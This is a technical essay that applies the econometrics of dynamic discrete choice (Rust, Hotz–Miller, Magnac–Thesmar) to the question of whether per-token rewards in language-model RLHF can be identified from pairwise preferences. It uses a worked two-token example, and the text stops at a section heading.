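# Recovering Per-Token Rewards from Preferences: What the Econometrics of Sequential Choice Shows

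## What is observed and what is to be recovered

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. But part of its training usually relies on comparisons of whole texts, in which a human or machine judge reads two complete responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring function to many such comparisons and then train the model to score well. Some methods also use the comparisons to infer a separate reward for every token in a response. This works only if the comparisons contain enough information to determine those rewards. Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s. They ask what a person's choices at each step reveal about how much each step was worth to that person.

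People want token rewards because it is hard to know which tokens were responsible for the result when a long answer receives only one score at the end. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as an active research problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, included 69 papers as of 31 July 2026. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) found that more accurate credit for individual tokens made models improve faster. However, they worked from existing outcome scores, and the problem is harder when the only evidence is somebody's comparisons.

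A reward per token might also help locate errors in a text. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model writes a database query that is right except for one column, and a training method with a single shared score rewards the whole query, including the wrong column. Per-token rewards might also help a reader interpret what a model has learned. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) planted a false salary and a false job level in a summary of a Reddit post, then coloured each token by a reward computed from a trained model. The errors stood out. They offer this as a qualitative illustration and call for larger studies.

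### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Following Rafailov and colleagues, we treat writing as a series of decisions. The state *s* is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action *a* is the next token, and appending it to the prefix gives the next state. Every response runs from its prompt to a special end-of-text token, after which no further reward accrues.

Text is simpler than most of what economists study because the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three unknowns behind a person's choices over time: the reward, the weight the person puts on the future, and the person's beliefs about how actions change the state. For text, the beliefs do not have to be estimated, since anyone can append a token and see the result. A prefix also contains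 its own history, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it.

A per-token reward is a number r(s, a) for adding token *a* to prefix *s*. Econometricians call the same object per-period or flow utility. The return of a response *y* is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(y) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step's reward relative to this step's. Economists usually write it as β and assume it is strictly below one. RLHF typically does not discount, so γ = 1 and the return is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

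The definition does not specify how the reward is distributed across the tokens. In ordinary RLHF the question hardly arises, because the last token receives the whole score and the earlier ones receive only a penalty for drifting from the initial model. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) attributes slow learning and poor final models to this arrangement. Rafailov and colleagues also find it odd that developers learn the reward as though the entire response were one action, then optimise the model token by token.

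### The judge's comparisons

A judge supplies a choice between two responses, *y* and *y′*, to one prompt. The usual link between such choices and returns is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the log-odds that the judge prefers *y* equal the difference of the two returns:

log [ P(y over y′) / P(y′ over y) ] = R(y) − R(y′)

If the returns are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either option. A gap of one gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the option with the higher return, and a gap of two gives about 7.4 to 1. This is a binary logit, the standard economic model of a choice between two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also describes it as a binary logit, but one in which the options are whole sequences of tokens.

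The formula depends only on differences between returns, so adding ten to the return of every response changes no probability. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make this point about any score that fits the data in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The level of the returns is therefore a matter of convention, even before we consider per-token rewards.

The size of the differences in return between responses can be recovered because the judge is inconsistent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that a perfectly consistent judge would reveal only the order of the responses. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the response with the lower return more often when the two returns are close, so with enough repeated comparisons, the frequency of these choices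 gives the difference between the returns. This depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

This is a substantial assumption. If a judge favours *y* over *y′* at odds of 3 to 1, and *y′* over a third response at 2 to 1, the odds for *y* over the third response must be 6 to 1. Real judges may break that rule, and some may even have circular preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the model is fitted anyway, with unlimited data the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the judge's own, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The fitted scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the judge was shown. Pooling many people's verdicts adds a further complication because, as Rawat stresses, the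 resulting score reflects some rule for weighing their preferences against one another.

The difficulty with tokens would remain even if these problems were absent and a single judge followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and answered any number of questions.

### Two splits of the same returns

A toy example shows why. It is invented, and the arithmetic on it, here and later, follows from the definitions rather than from any published source. There is one prompt, two tokens, A and B, and exactly two steps, which makes four responses. Their returns, with γ = 1, are

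AA = 2, AB = 0, BA = 1, BB = 1.

One can think of A as an ambitious opening that works only if the right second token follows it, and of B as a safe opening after which the second token makes no difference. The judge prefers AA to AB with probability 0.88. It prefers AA to each of BA and BB with probability 0.73, and prefers each of BA and BB to AB with the same probability. It is indifferent between BA and BB.

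The four returns are made up of six per-token rewards, one for each opening and one for each second token after each opening. Here are two ways to fill them in.

| Prefix | Token added | Late split | Early split |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | A | 0 | 2 |
| prompt | B | 0 | 1 |
| prompt + A | A | 2 | 0 |
| prompt + A | B | 0 | −2 |
| prompt + B | A | 1 | 0 |
| prompt + B | B | 1 | 0 |

The rewards in each column add up to the same four returns. For example, AB's return is 0 + 0 in the late split and 2 − 2 in the early one. The judge's probabilities depend only on returns, so they are exactly the same under both splits for every comparison.

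Yet the two columns imply different explanations for why AB is the worst of the four responses. On the late split, both tokens have a reward of zero, so neither stands out as the mistake. On the early split, A is the best opening and the second token is the mistake. A third table fits the judge's preferences equally well but makes the opening the mistake. It assigns −1 to opening with A, then 3 to a second A or 1 to a B, and keeps the late split's figures for the other opening.

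None of these tables is especially odd. The late split puts all the reward on the final token, as ordinary RLHF does. The early split gives each opening token the highest total still reachable after it, and gives the second token a negative reward equal to any shortfall. In general, one can raise the reward of an opening by any amount and lower both of the rewards that may follow it by the same amount without changing any total, which machine-learning researchers call potential shaping. In all three tables, a second A is worth two more than a B after an opening A, and the second token makes no difference after an opening B. So the comparisons give some information about individual tokens, but they don't determine how to divide credit between a token and the tokens after it.

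The problem remains when the discount factor is below one. With γ = 0.9, the late split implies log-odds of 0.9 for AA over BA and the early split implies 1, so an analyst who knew γ could rule out at least one of these tables. But adding 1 to the reward of an opening and subtracting 1/0.9, rather than 1, from both rewards after it still leaves the returns unchanged.

### Identification

The econometric definition of identification in *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) starts from two things: everything one could learn from unlimited amounts of the available data, and the quantity one wants to know. The quantity is identified if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Two values that could both lie behind the same data are observationally equivalent, and the identified set consists of all values equivalent to the true one. For parametric models, *A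 general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) reports the statistical definition, which requires the map from parameters to distributions of data to be injective, meaning that no two parameter values produce the same distribution.

In the toy example, the goal is to recover the table of six rewards. Unlimited data would provide six probabilities, one for each pair of responses. The late split and the early split are observationally equivalent because they imply the same six probabilities. Both belong to the identified set, along with infinitely many other tables.

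Lewbel insists that identification comes logically before estimation. Another million comparisons would sharpen the estimates of the six probabilities but leave the identified set the same size. A bigger network or a better optimiser would not shrink it either. An algorithm will still return some table, and may return the same one every time, but only because a feature of the algorithm selects it, such as a convention about where reward goes by default. The designers of token-level methods know this. *Se-DPO* (2026) briefly concedes that its token rewards are not unique and adopts one version of them as a convention. Its method is a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without first fitting a separate scoring function.

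Further assumptions or another kind of data can sometimes solve this problem. Lewbel gives the textbook example. Records of prices and quantities sold do not by themselves reveal a supply curve, because every sale reflects both buyers and sellers. But if buyers' incomes shift demand and have no direct effect on supply, changes in income move the market along the supply curve and trace it out. The argument fails if incomes do not affect demand.

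Rawat calls identification the defining challenge of econometrics. Economists have thought harder about it than most because they mostly have to take their data as they find them. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had simulators and could generate whatever experience they wanted, so they worried more about computation. Training on preferences puts them partly in the economists' position. They can sample as many responses as they like, but they observe the judge's reward only through the judge's verdicts.

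How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the recovered reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues point out that there is no need to identify the true reward if every candidate in the identified set leads to the same result downstream, and that may well be so for some kinds of training. It is not so for fault-finding, because the late and early splits put the fault in different places.

### People who choose and people who judge

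Economists' results do not transfer directly to this setting because economists usually have a different kind of data. Their central tool, the dynamic discrete choice model, describes a forward-looking person who picks among a few options at each step. Rawat and Rust describe the data as sequences of states and chosen actions, one sequence for each of many individuals. From these, the analyst can estimate choice probabilities, or how often people in a given state take each option. People in the same recorded state choose differently, and the model attributes this to preference shocks, which are parts of utility that the chooser knows and the analyst does not. The identification problem is whether the analyst can recover the rewards from the choice probabilities.

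In the toy example, such data would come from a writer who picks the tokens herself. Three probabilities would describe her choices: how often she opens with A, how often she adds an A after an A, and how often she adds an A after a B. The judge sees only finished responses and never picks a token. If most of the responses open with B, we learn something about the language model that wrote them but nothing about the judge's taste.

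The two records are hard to interpret for different reasons. When the writer opens with A, she may like A for its own sake or may be planning to follow it with another A, so the analyst has to separate the present reward from the anticipated one. The judge sees the whole of AA and has nothing to anticipate, but the verdict reflects only the total reward of both tokens, whereas the writer chooses the second token separately, after the first is settled. Randomness enters the writer's choices at every token and the judge's verdict once per comparison.

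*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) models human feedback the way economists model sequential choice. The human takes an action at every step, looking ahead with some discount factor. The method first estimates the total value of each action, then calculates the reward for each step from those values. Even with this richer record, it needs the extra assumption that one designated action has value zero in every state, because adding the same constant to the values of all the actions in a state would leave the person's behaviour unchanged. The model suits a driver or a doctor adjusting a treatment, but not someone who clicks on the better of two essays.

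Skalse and colleagues note that dynamic discrete choice and related fields do not typically use preferences over whole sequences as data. The mathematics still overlaps considerably, since a logit formula describes both the writer's choice of a token and the judge's choice of a response. Some econometric work makes this connection explicit, but Rawat describes it as an emerging literature of working papers and not yet a settled synthesis.

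## Utility from step-by-step choices: the econometric model and its limits, 1987 to 2002

Suppose we can watch the writer herself choose each token, and want to know what each was worth to her. Economists have a standard model for such data, and it comes from a study of bus maintenance. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) analysed the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher either kept each bus's engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. Keeping it meant another month of running costs, which presumably rise with mileage and include the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing it cost several thousand dollars and reset the engine's mileage to zero. Rust had ten years of odometer readings and replacement records, and he estimated the model on 104 of the buses. He had no record of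 the running costs, so he tried to infer them from Zurcher's decisions.

A manager who minimises long-run costs and looks only at the odometer should replace an engine once its mileage passes some threshold. But Zurcher replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300. An analyst could add a random error to the threshold rule, but Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because it assumes both that Zurcher optimises and that he departs from the optimum at random. Rust instead put the randomness inside the decision problem as preference shocks, which represent things Zurcher knew that the odometer does not show, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays.

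The first of Rust's three assumptions about the shocks is that they are additive, so the utility of option *a* in state *s* is r(s, a) + ε(a), where r depends on what the analyst can see and ε(a) is the shock to that option.

The second is conditional independence. Given the current state, the current shocks are independent of earlier ones, and a shock affects the next state only through the choice it leads to. For our writer, this means that once we know the prefix, a passing fancy for the token A at the first step doesn't help us predict her fancies at the second.

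The third assumption is that the shocks are drawn independently for each option from a type I extreme-value, or Gumbel, distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. Its main advantage is convenience. Normally distributed shocks would be at least as natural, but, as Rawat and Rust point out, they don't lead to closed formulas. Rust also fixed the mean and variance of the shocks by convention, because neither can be inferred from choices alone.

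He worried most about the assumption of conditional independence, and he tested it. If it holds, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once we know the mileage. He found no strong evidence against it for one group of 1975 buses, but strong evidence against it for the newer buses and for all the buses together. The assumption may have failed because some buses differed in lasting ways that he had not recorded.

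### From shocks to choice probabilities

Let Q(s, a) be the value of choosing *a* at prefix *s* and choosing well from then on, leaving out the current shock. Write s+a for the prefix with *a* appended. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s+a)

where V(s+a) is the expected value of arriving at the new prefix, before the writer knows what shocks she will have there. (For a bus, one would average over next month's possible mileages. For text there is only one possible next prefix.) At each step the writer picks the token with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so V(s) is the expected value of that maximum.

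The Gumbel distribution makes this expectation easy to find. In its basic form, the probability that a shock falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that every option's total falls below x is the product of such terms:

∏ₐ exp(−e^(−(x − Q(s, a)))) = exp(−e^(−x) Σₐ e^(Q(s, a)))

The right-hand side is the same distribution again, moved along by the logarithm of the sum. The best of several Gumbel totals is therefore itself Gumbel, and if we centre the shocks so that their mean is zero, its expected value is

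V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

This is the soft value of the prefix, which economists also use as the value of a whole group of options. Putting it into the first equation gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ log Σ_b exp Q(s+a, b)

An ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q(s+a, b) in place of the log-sum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the two never differ by more than the logarithm of the number of options, and that with γ below one the soft equation has exactly one bounded solution. For text of limited length, one can solve the equation by working backwards from the end, even with γ = 1.

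The choice probabilities follow from a small thought experiment. Raise the value of one token by a tiny amount. The writer gains that amount on the occasions when she picks the token and gains essentially nothing otherwise, so V(s) rises by the amount times the probability that she picks it. In other words, the probability is the derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s, a). Rust proved this for a broad class of shock distributions. In the Gumbel case, differentiating the log-sum gives

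π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This is the logit formula economists had long used for one-off choices, with total values in place of current utilities. If the writer's choice didn't affect the future, the γV terms would be the same for every option and would cancel, leaving the one-off formula.

We now give the writer in the toy example the per-token rewards of the late split, with γ = 1 and shocks of unit scale. We leave out the penalty that RLHF adds for drifting from an initial model. After opening with A, she gets a reward of 2 for a second A and 0 for B, so the log-odds of a second A are 2 and she writes it with probability 0.88. The soft value of that prefix is log(e² + 1) = 2.127. After opening with B, she gets a reward of 1 for either token, so she is equally likely to write each. The soft value there is 1 + log 2 = 1.693, which is more than 1 because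 she sees the shocks before choosing and can pick the token they favor. The openings have no reward of their own, so the log-odds of opening with A are the difference in soft values, 2.127 − 1.693 = 0.434, and she does so about 61% of the time.

Even with unlimited observations of this writer, an analyst could learn only the numbers 0.434, 2 and 0. A writer whose rewards followed the early split would produce the same three numbers.

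### Unseen tastes or a wish for variety

Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same formulas from another direction. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its policy. Entropy is −Σ π log π, which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all options are equally likely. At a single prefix, the agent chooses probabilities qₐ to maximise

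Σₐ qₐ Q(s, a) − Σₐ qₐ log qₐ.

At the maximum, Q(s, a) − log qₐ must be the same for every token, because otherwise the agent could gain by shifting a little probability from one token to another. So qₐ is proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the logit formula, called softmax in machine learning. The maximum is log Σ exp Q(s, a), called the soft value.

Rawat and Rust explain the match by calculating the average shock to an option when the person chooses it. For centred unit-scale Gumbel shocks, this average is −log π(a | s). It is large for rarely chosen options because a person must have an unusually strong passing reason to choose one. Averaging −log π over the choices gives the entropy, so the bonus that machine-learning researchers add by hand equals the average unseen utility that economists already had in their model. In the toy example, this bonus is the log 2 in the value of the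 prefix that begins with B.

The two fields nevertheless explain variation in behaviour differently. In the economists' account, the writer always does what is best for her at that moment, and looks random only to someone who cannot see her shocks. In the other account, she has no shocks and randomises on purpose, either because varied behaviour is rewarding in itself or because a designer wants the agent to keep exploring. Rawat and Rust find this odd as an account of people, and ask why anyone should care about the entropy of their own decision rule. They mention a possible answer from Matějka and McKay, in which the entropy term represents the effort of finding out about the options, but that model covers only a single choice rather than a sequence.

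Kang proves that the two models generate the same distribution of states and actions, provided the scale of the shocks matches the weight on entropy, so no record of choices could show which is right. Either model can be converted mechanically into the other, because adding Gumbel noise to a language model's scores and taking the largest is a way of sampling from its softmax. The models have different implications for welfare. If the shocks are real tastes, the writer actually enjoys the extra 0.693 after an opening B, whereas an exploration bonus may be only a training device.

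### Reading values off choices

Rust's way of estimating the model was slow. For each trial set of parameters, his program had to solve the whole dynamic problem and then compare the predicted choices with the real ones. On his IBM PC, one such evaluation took about four minutes. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to go in the opposite direction, from the choices to the values. With Gumbel shocks it takes one line, since dividing one choice probability by another removes V(s):

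log [ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Hotz and Miller proved that such an inversion also exists for other shock distributions, as long as the analyst knows the distribution. The same idea gives the value of a prefix from the value and choice probability of any one option, because V(s) = Q(s, b) − log π(b | s). If a person rarely chooses *b*, having the other options available must be worth much more than *b* alone.

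They used this to study contraception among married couples in a 1975 American survey. One option was sterilization, which they treated as irreversible, and this makes the calculation easier. In a simplified version of their model, a couple who sterilize have no more births or decisions ahead, so the value of sterilization is just the expected utility of the children they already have. The value of waiting is harder to calculate, because the couple might have another child and might sterilize later. But the analyst can calculate it from how often couples with each possible family size sterilize in the following period, without solving the problem backwards from the end of life.

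It is tempting to read the log-odds as a measure of how much more the person likes *a* than *b*. They do measure this, but only if "likes" includes everything that the choice leads to. Written out in full,

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = r(s, a) − r(s, b) + γ [ V(s+a) − V(s+b) ].

The inversion gives the left-hand side. In the toy example, opening with A is worth 0.434 more in total than opening with B. On the late split, all of that difference comes from better prospects after A. On the early split, A's current reward is 1 higher than B's, but the prospects after A are worse by 0.566. The inversion alone does not separate current reward from later prospects. Hotz and Miller separated them by assuming particular forms for the utility of children, consumption and each method of contraception.

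### Fitting the same choices with any discount factor

Rust thought he had tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. He fitted his model twice, once with γ = 0.9999 and once with γ = 0, which describes a myopic manager who compares only this month's costs. When running costs were assumed to rise linearly with mileage, the forward-looking version fitted significantly better, and he concluded that Zurcher was not myopic. Later work found discrepancies in how Rust and others had processed the data, but *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* replicated his tests and obtained essentially the same p-values.

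The more serious difficulty is that, in Rust's own results, the advantage of the forward-looking model shrank as he tried more flexible shapes for the cost function. These are his log-likelihoods for all the buses together, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

| Running costs as a function of mileage | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
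| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any function at all | −261.64 | −261.64 |

The test comparing γ = 0.9999 with γ = 0 assumes that costs are linear, and its result depends entirely on that assumption. With a cubic cost function, the myopic model (γ = 0) fits very slightly better, and with no restriction on costs the two models fit identically. Rust correctly concluded in a footnote that the discount factor cannot be inferred without some prior knowledge of the form of utility.

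This did not trouble him much, because he thought we often already know something about the discount factor. The myopic model fits Zurcher's choices only if running costs climb implausibly fast. Rust used the actual price of a replacement engine to convert his estimates into dollars, and in the forward-looking model, monthly costs on the newer buses rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles. The same conversion gives about $126 for his myopic estimates. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost some $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, and someone at the company would surely have noticed. This is a good argument, but it relies on what we know about buses, not on any further evidence from Zurcher's choices. It's much less obvious what would make a token's reward implausible.

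According to *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002), Manski (1993) showed in *Dynamic Choice in Social Settings* that every dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one with a discount factor of zero. A forward-looking model therefore never fits unrestricted choice data better than a myopic one.

With Gumbel shocks, the reason is easy to see. We can set the reward for each action to the log of the probability that the person chooses it, r(s, a) = log π(a | s). A myopic person with these rewards behaves exactly as observed, because the softmax of log π is π. Rawat and Rust observe that this trivial reward also satisfies the soft Bellman equation of the dynamic model. The probabilities at each state sum to one, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0, and the same rewards fit the behaviour for every discount factor γ. For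 our writer, the reward is −0.50 for opening with A and −0.93 for opening with B, a difference of 0.434. The choices cannot rule out this reward, even though it is implausible that a person's utility from an action is the logarithm of how often they do it.

### What must be fixed in advance

By 1994 Rust had stated that models of this kind are, in general, not identified. Magnac and Thesmar went further and worked out exactly how much is missing. Their Proposition 2 lists the things that an analyst has to supply before the choices can determine anything else:

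- the discount factor;
- the distribution of the preference shocks;
- the current utility of one reference option, in every state;
- the value of that same option in the next period, again in every state.

Once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution and the reference utilities, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces the observed choices perfectly. Under the proposition, this holds whatever values the analyst picks, so a good fit is no evidence that those values are correct.

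The proof is constructive, meaning that it gives a recipe for calculating the utilities, and with Gumbel shocks the recipe is short. Call the reference option K. First, use the Hotz–Miller inversion to turn the choice probabilities at each state into differences in value between each option and K. Second, for each state that could come next, start from the assumed value of K there and add −log π(K | s′). This gives the soft value V(s′) of the state. Third, subtract the discounted future from both sides of the comparison:

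r(s, a) = r(s, K) + log [ π(a | s) / π(K | s) ] − γ [ V(s+a) − V(s+K) ]

Everything on the right-hand side of the formula is either observed or assumed, so the left-hand side has a single value. A different assumption gives a different utility that fits the choices equally well. For other shock distributions, Magnac and Thesmar replace the two logarithms with the corresponding functions of the choice probabilities. This can change the relative sizes of the gaps in value as well as their units. If the toy writer's shocks were normal, her three probabilities would imply that the gap in value after an opening A is about 4.35 times the gap at the first step, instead of 4.61 times.

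We have only three log-odds from which to recover the writer's six rewards, so we lack one number per prefix even if we know γ and the shocks. Kang restates this ambiguity in terms of potential shaping. For a given discount factor and unit Gumbel shocks, two reward functions lead to the same choices exactly when they differ by a shaping term, which has one free number for each state.

### Which difference the choices do determine

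Magnac and Thesmar then ask what an analyst can learn by fixing the discount factor and the shock distribution while knowing nothing about the reference option, K. Their Corollary 3 says that the analyst can still recover one kind of quantity, the difference in expected value between two plans. The person takes option *a* now under the first plan and K now under the second. Under both plans, the person takes K in the next period and behaves optimally after that.

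In the toy example there is no "afterwards", so the plans are simply responses. With B as the reference option and γ = 1, the plans are AB and BB. The soft value of a prefix exceeds the value of adding B there by −log π(B | s), which is 2.127 after an opening A and 0.693 after an opening B. So the difference between the plans is

0.434 − (2.127 − 0.693) = −1,

and the return of AB is indeed 1 less than that of BB. We have recovered a true fact about the writer's preferences from nothing but her token probabilities, a discount factor and a shock distribution. But it is a fact about two complete responses. The difference combines the two opening tokens with the two Bs that follow them, and those Bs need not be worth the same.

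In a static model, the corollary would give the difference in current utility between *a* and K directly, because there would be no next period. Magnac and Thesmar stress this contrast. Setting one option's utility to zero is routine in models of one-off choices, where only differences in utility matter and this step leaves them unchanged, but over several periods it can change the differences inferred from the choices.

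### The example under different assumptions

Each of the four columns in the following table is a complete set of rewards for the toy example, and each produces a writer with log-odds of 0.434, 2 and 0. The first three columns have γ = 1.

| Prefix | Token added | All reward on the last token | B worth zero everywhere | A worth zero everywhere | γ = 0, B worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | A | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.434 |
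| prompt | B | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| prompt + A | A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| prompt + A | B | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| prompt + B | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| prompt + B | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **First-step difference, A minus B** | | **0** | **−1** | **1** | **0.434** |

How much better or worse A is than B as an opening token, in current reward, depends on what we assume. If only the last token earns a reward, there is no difference. If B is worth zero wherever it occurs, A is worse by 1. If the writer is myopic, A is better by 0.434, because her log-odds then measure only current reward.

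The third column differs from the second only in which token we set to zero, yet the first-step difference changes from −1 to 1. An analyst who used the table to decide whether A was a good way to begin would reach opposite conclusions depending on the reference token. The discount factor can also reverse the sign. With B worth zero everywhere, the first-step difference is 0.434 − 1.434γ, which is positive if γ is below about 0.30 and negative if it is above.

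As in the tables for the judge, the second-step differences are the same in every column. Nothing follows the last token, so the writer's choice of that token is static.

These results bear on a disagreement about the zero-utility assumption. Kang, who calls the reference option an anchor action, insists that the assumption is a normalization and not a restriction. Rawat and Rust say that it is far from innocuous, and that if it is wrong, the estimated rewards will not equal the true ones even though the model fits behaviour perfectly. Kang is right that the assumption rules out no behaviour, because some reward function with B set to zero will fit whatever the writer does. But Rawat and Rust also have a point, because the assumption fixes a separate number at every prefix, whereas a harmless convention would fix only the overall level of utility. The numbers at later prefixes also affect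 what we infer about earlier tokens. We are therefore assuming that the reference token is worth the same after every prefix, which may be false.

Sometimes there is good reason to believe such a restriction. Rust's model assumes that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage, which is sensible because the price of a rebuilt engine doesn't depend on how far the old one has travelled. With that restriction, Rust could estimate the size of the replacement cost. It is hard to think of a token whose value is similarly constant, since even the value of a common word like "not" varies from sentence to sentence.

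### Endings and absorbing states

Every response ends, which might seem to help recover per-token rewards because economists often rely on similar features. One is an absorbing state, which a person cannot leave, such as sterilization in the work of Hotz and Miller. Another is a terminal date, a final period at which the analyst takes some values as known.

Magnac and Thesmar show that neither an absorbing reference option nor known values at a terminal date solves the problem by itself. If the reference option is absorbing, a person who takes it has no further choices. This simplifies the calculation, and the analyst can check it against the data, since nobody should ever be seen leaving the option. But it doesn't determine what the option is worth. If the known terminal values include those of several options, the analyst can test them against the last period's choices. If they concern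 only the reference option, they supply what the recipe needs for that date, but the analyst still has to make an assumption about the reference option at every earlier date.

The toy example already has a terminal date, since nothing follows the second token. We used that fact in every column of the table, but the columns still differ.

An analyst might go further and assume that the end-of-text token has a reward of zero after every prefix at which the writer could use it. This would identify the rewards because it fixes the reward of a reference option in every state, whether or not that option ends the text. The assumption is doubtful for written text, though, because stopping mid-sentence is hardly as good as stopping after a complete answer. Magnac and Thesmar have more success with exclusion restrictions, which assume that some variable affects the future but not current value, and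 which can identify the discount factor.

### When the choosers differ

The results so far assume that people in the same recorded state differ only in their passing shocks. If they also have lasting differences that the analyst cannot see, conditional independence fails, as it seems to have done for many of Zurcher's buses. These lasting differences, which Magnac and Thesmar call types, add further ambiguity.

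But the mix of types changes from one step to the next. Suppose the toy data come from two equally common kinds of writer. One kind opens with A 90% of the time and the other 31% of the time, which averages out to the observed 61%. The first kind then wrote about 74% of the texts that begin with A. We see a second A in 88% of those texts, which could be because the first kind writes it 90% of the time and the second kind 83%, or because the first kind writes it 95% of the time and the second 68%. These pairs imply different rewards for both kinds of writer, and we cannot tell from the pooled data which pair is right. We also assumed the opening rates of 90% and 31%, which we could not have learned from the data.

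Proposition 6 of Magnac and Thesmar makes this precise in a deliberately easy case. There are two options and two types of agent, which differ in their tastes but not in how the state changes. The analyst already knows the discount factor, the shock distribution and the utility of the reference option, which is absorbing and has zero utility. This would be enough to determine the remaining utilities if there were only one type, but with two the analyst must also assume the share of each type and how one of them behaves. The assumed behaviour can be almost anything within limits set by the observed averages. Once these assumptions are made, the utilities of both types are determined.

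They do show that the analyst can recover the utilities before some final period under two assumptions, given the sizes of the groups and some technical conditions. The first is that a person's type adds the same constant to the utility of the non-reference option in every state. The second is that the type stops mattering from that final period onwards. Both assumptions restrict tastes, so the analyst has to defend them on other grounds.

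This last problem does not arise for a single language model, because its next-token probabilities depend on the prefix and not on a hidden type. It does arise for a collection of texts written by many people. A researcher who pooled the texts and treated them as the work of one forward-looking writer could fit the pooled probabilities exactly, but the recovered rewards might not belong to any of the actual writers.

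## Identifying the discount factor, 2002 to 2026

We can learn almost nothing about the discount factor from a judge's comparisons of complete responses unless we assume something about the rewards. Each prefix occurs at only one depth in the tree of possible texts, so we can rescale the rewards at each depth separately. If a table of rewards fits the comparisons with γ = 1, we can choose any other positive γ and divide every reward at depth *t* by γ^t, counting the first token as depth zero. Discounting then multiplies each reward by γ^t, so every return stays the same. With γ = 0.5, for example, the late split's second-token rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1 become 4, 0, 2 and 2, and the judge's six probabilities don't change. We can rule out only γ = 0, because a judge who ignored the second token would be indifferent between AA and AB.

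A writer's token-by-token choices do not identify her discount factor by themselves, because they fit any value, including zero. Most applied economists assume a value, usually between 0.9 and 0.99, as Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*. When economists do estimate it, they often get lower values.

Many of those estimates rely on an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that changes a person's prospects but not her current payoff from an action. If her choices respond to that variable, she must care about the future, and the size of the response shows how much. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) mentions a study of game consoles that relied on the expected quality of future releases, which affects a buyer's prospects but not her current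 payoff.

### Restricting the gap between two plans

Magnac and Thesmar gave a formal version of this idea in their Proposition 4. It uses the difference described earlier between two plans, which start with option *a* and with the reference option K and both take K next. They call this difference the current value, although it includes future utility. If we write it as U(s, a), the log-odds of a choice split into two parts:

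log [ π(a | s) / π(K | s) ] = U(s, a) + γ [ m(s+a) − m(s+K) ]

Here m(s′) = −log π(K | s′), which measures the value at s′ of having options other than K. The data supply everything in this equation except U and γ. Suppose we know that U is the same in two states. Subtracting one state's equation from the other's cancels U and leaves a linear equation in γ, which has exactly one solution if the bracketed term differs between the two states.

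To apply this to the toy example, we need a second prompt, because only the writer's first token is followed by another. Suppose that on the second prompt she is equally likely to write either token after either opening, so the bracketed term is zero. On the original prompt, with B as the reference option, the bracketed term is 2.127 − 0.693 = 1.434. If she opens with A 27% of the time on the second prompt, her log-odds of choosing A are −1, compared with 0.434 on the original prompt. The difference is 1.434, which equals the difference in the bracketed term, so γ = 1. If she opened with A 38% of the time, γ would be 0.64.

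All of this requires U to be the same for both prompts, which here means that AB falls short of BB by the same amount in each. That seems hard to know. Abbring and Daljord make the same complaint about economic applications. The current value includes both present utility and the value of later choices, so an event that changes a person's prospects will usually change the current value too. They also found that applied researchers often cite Proposition 4 as if it concerned utility alone.

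### Restricting utility itself

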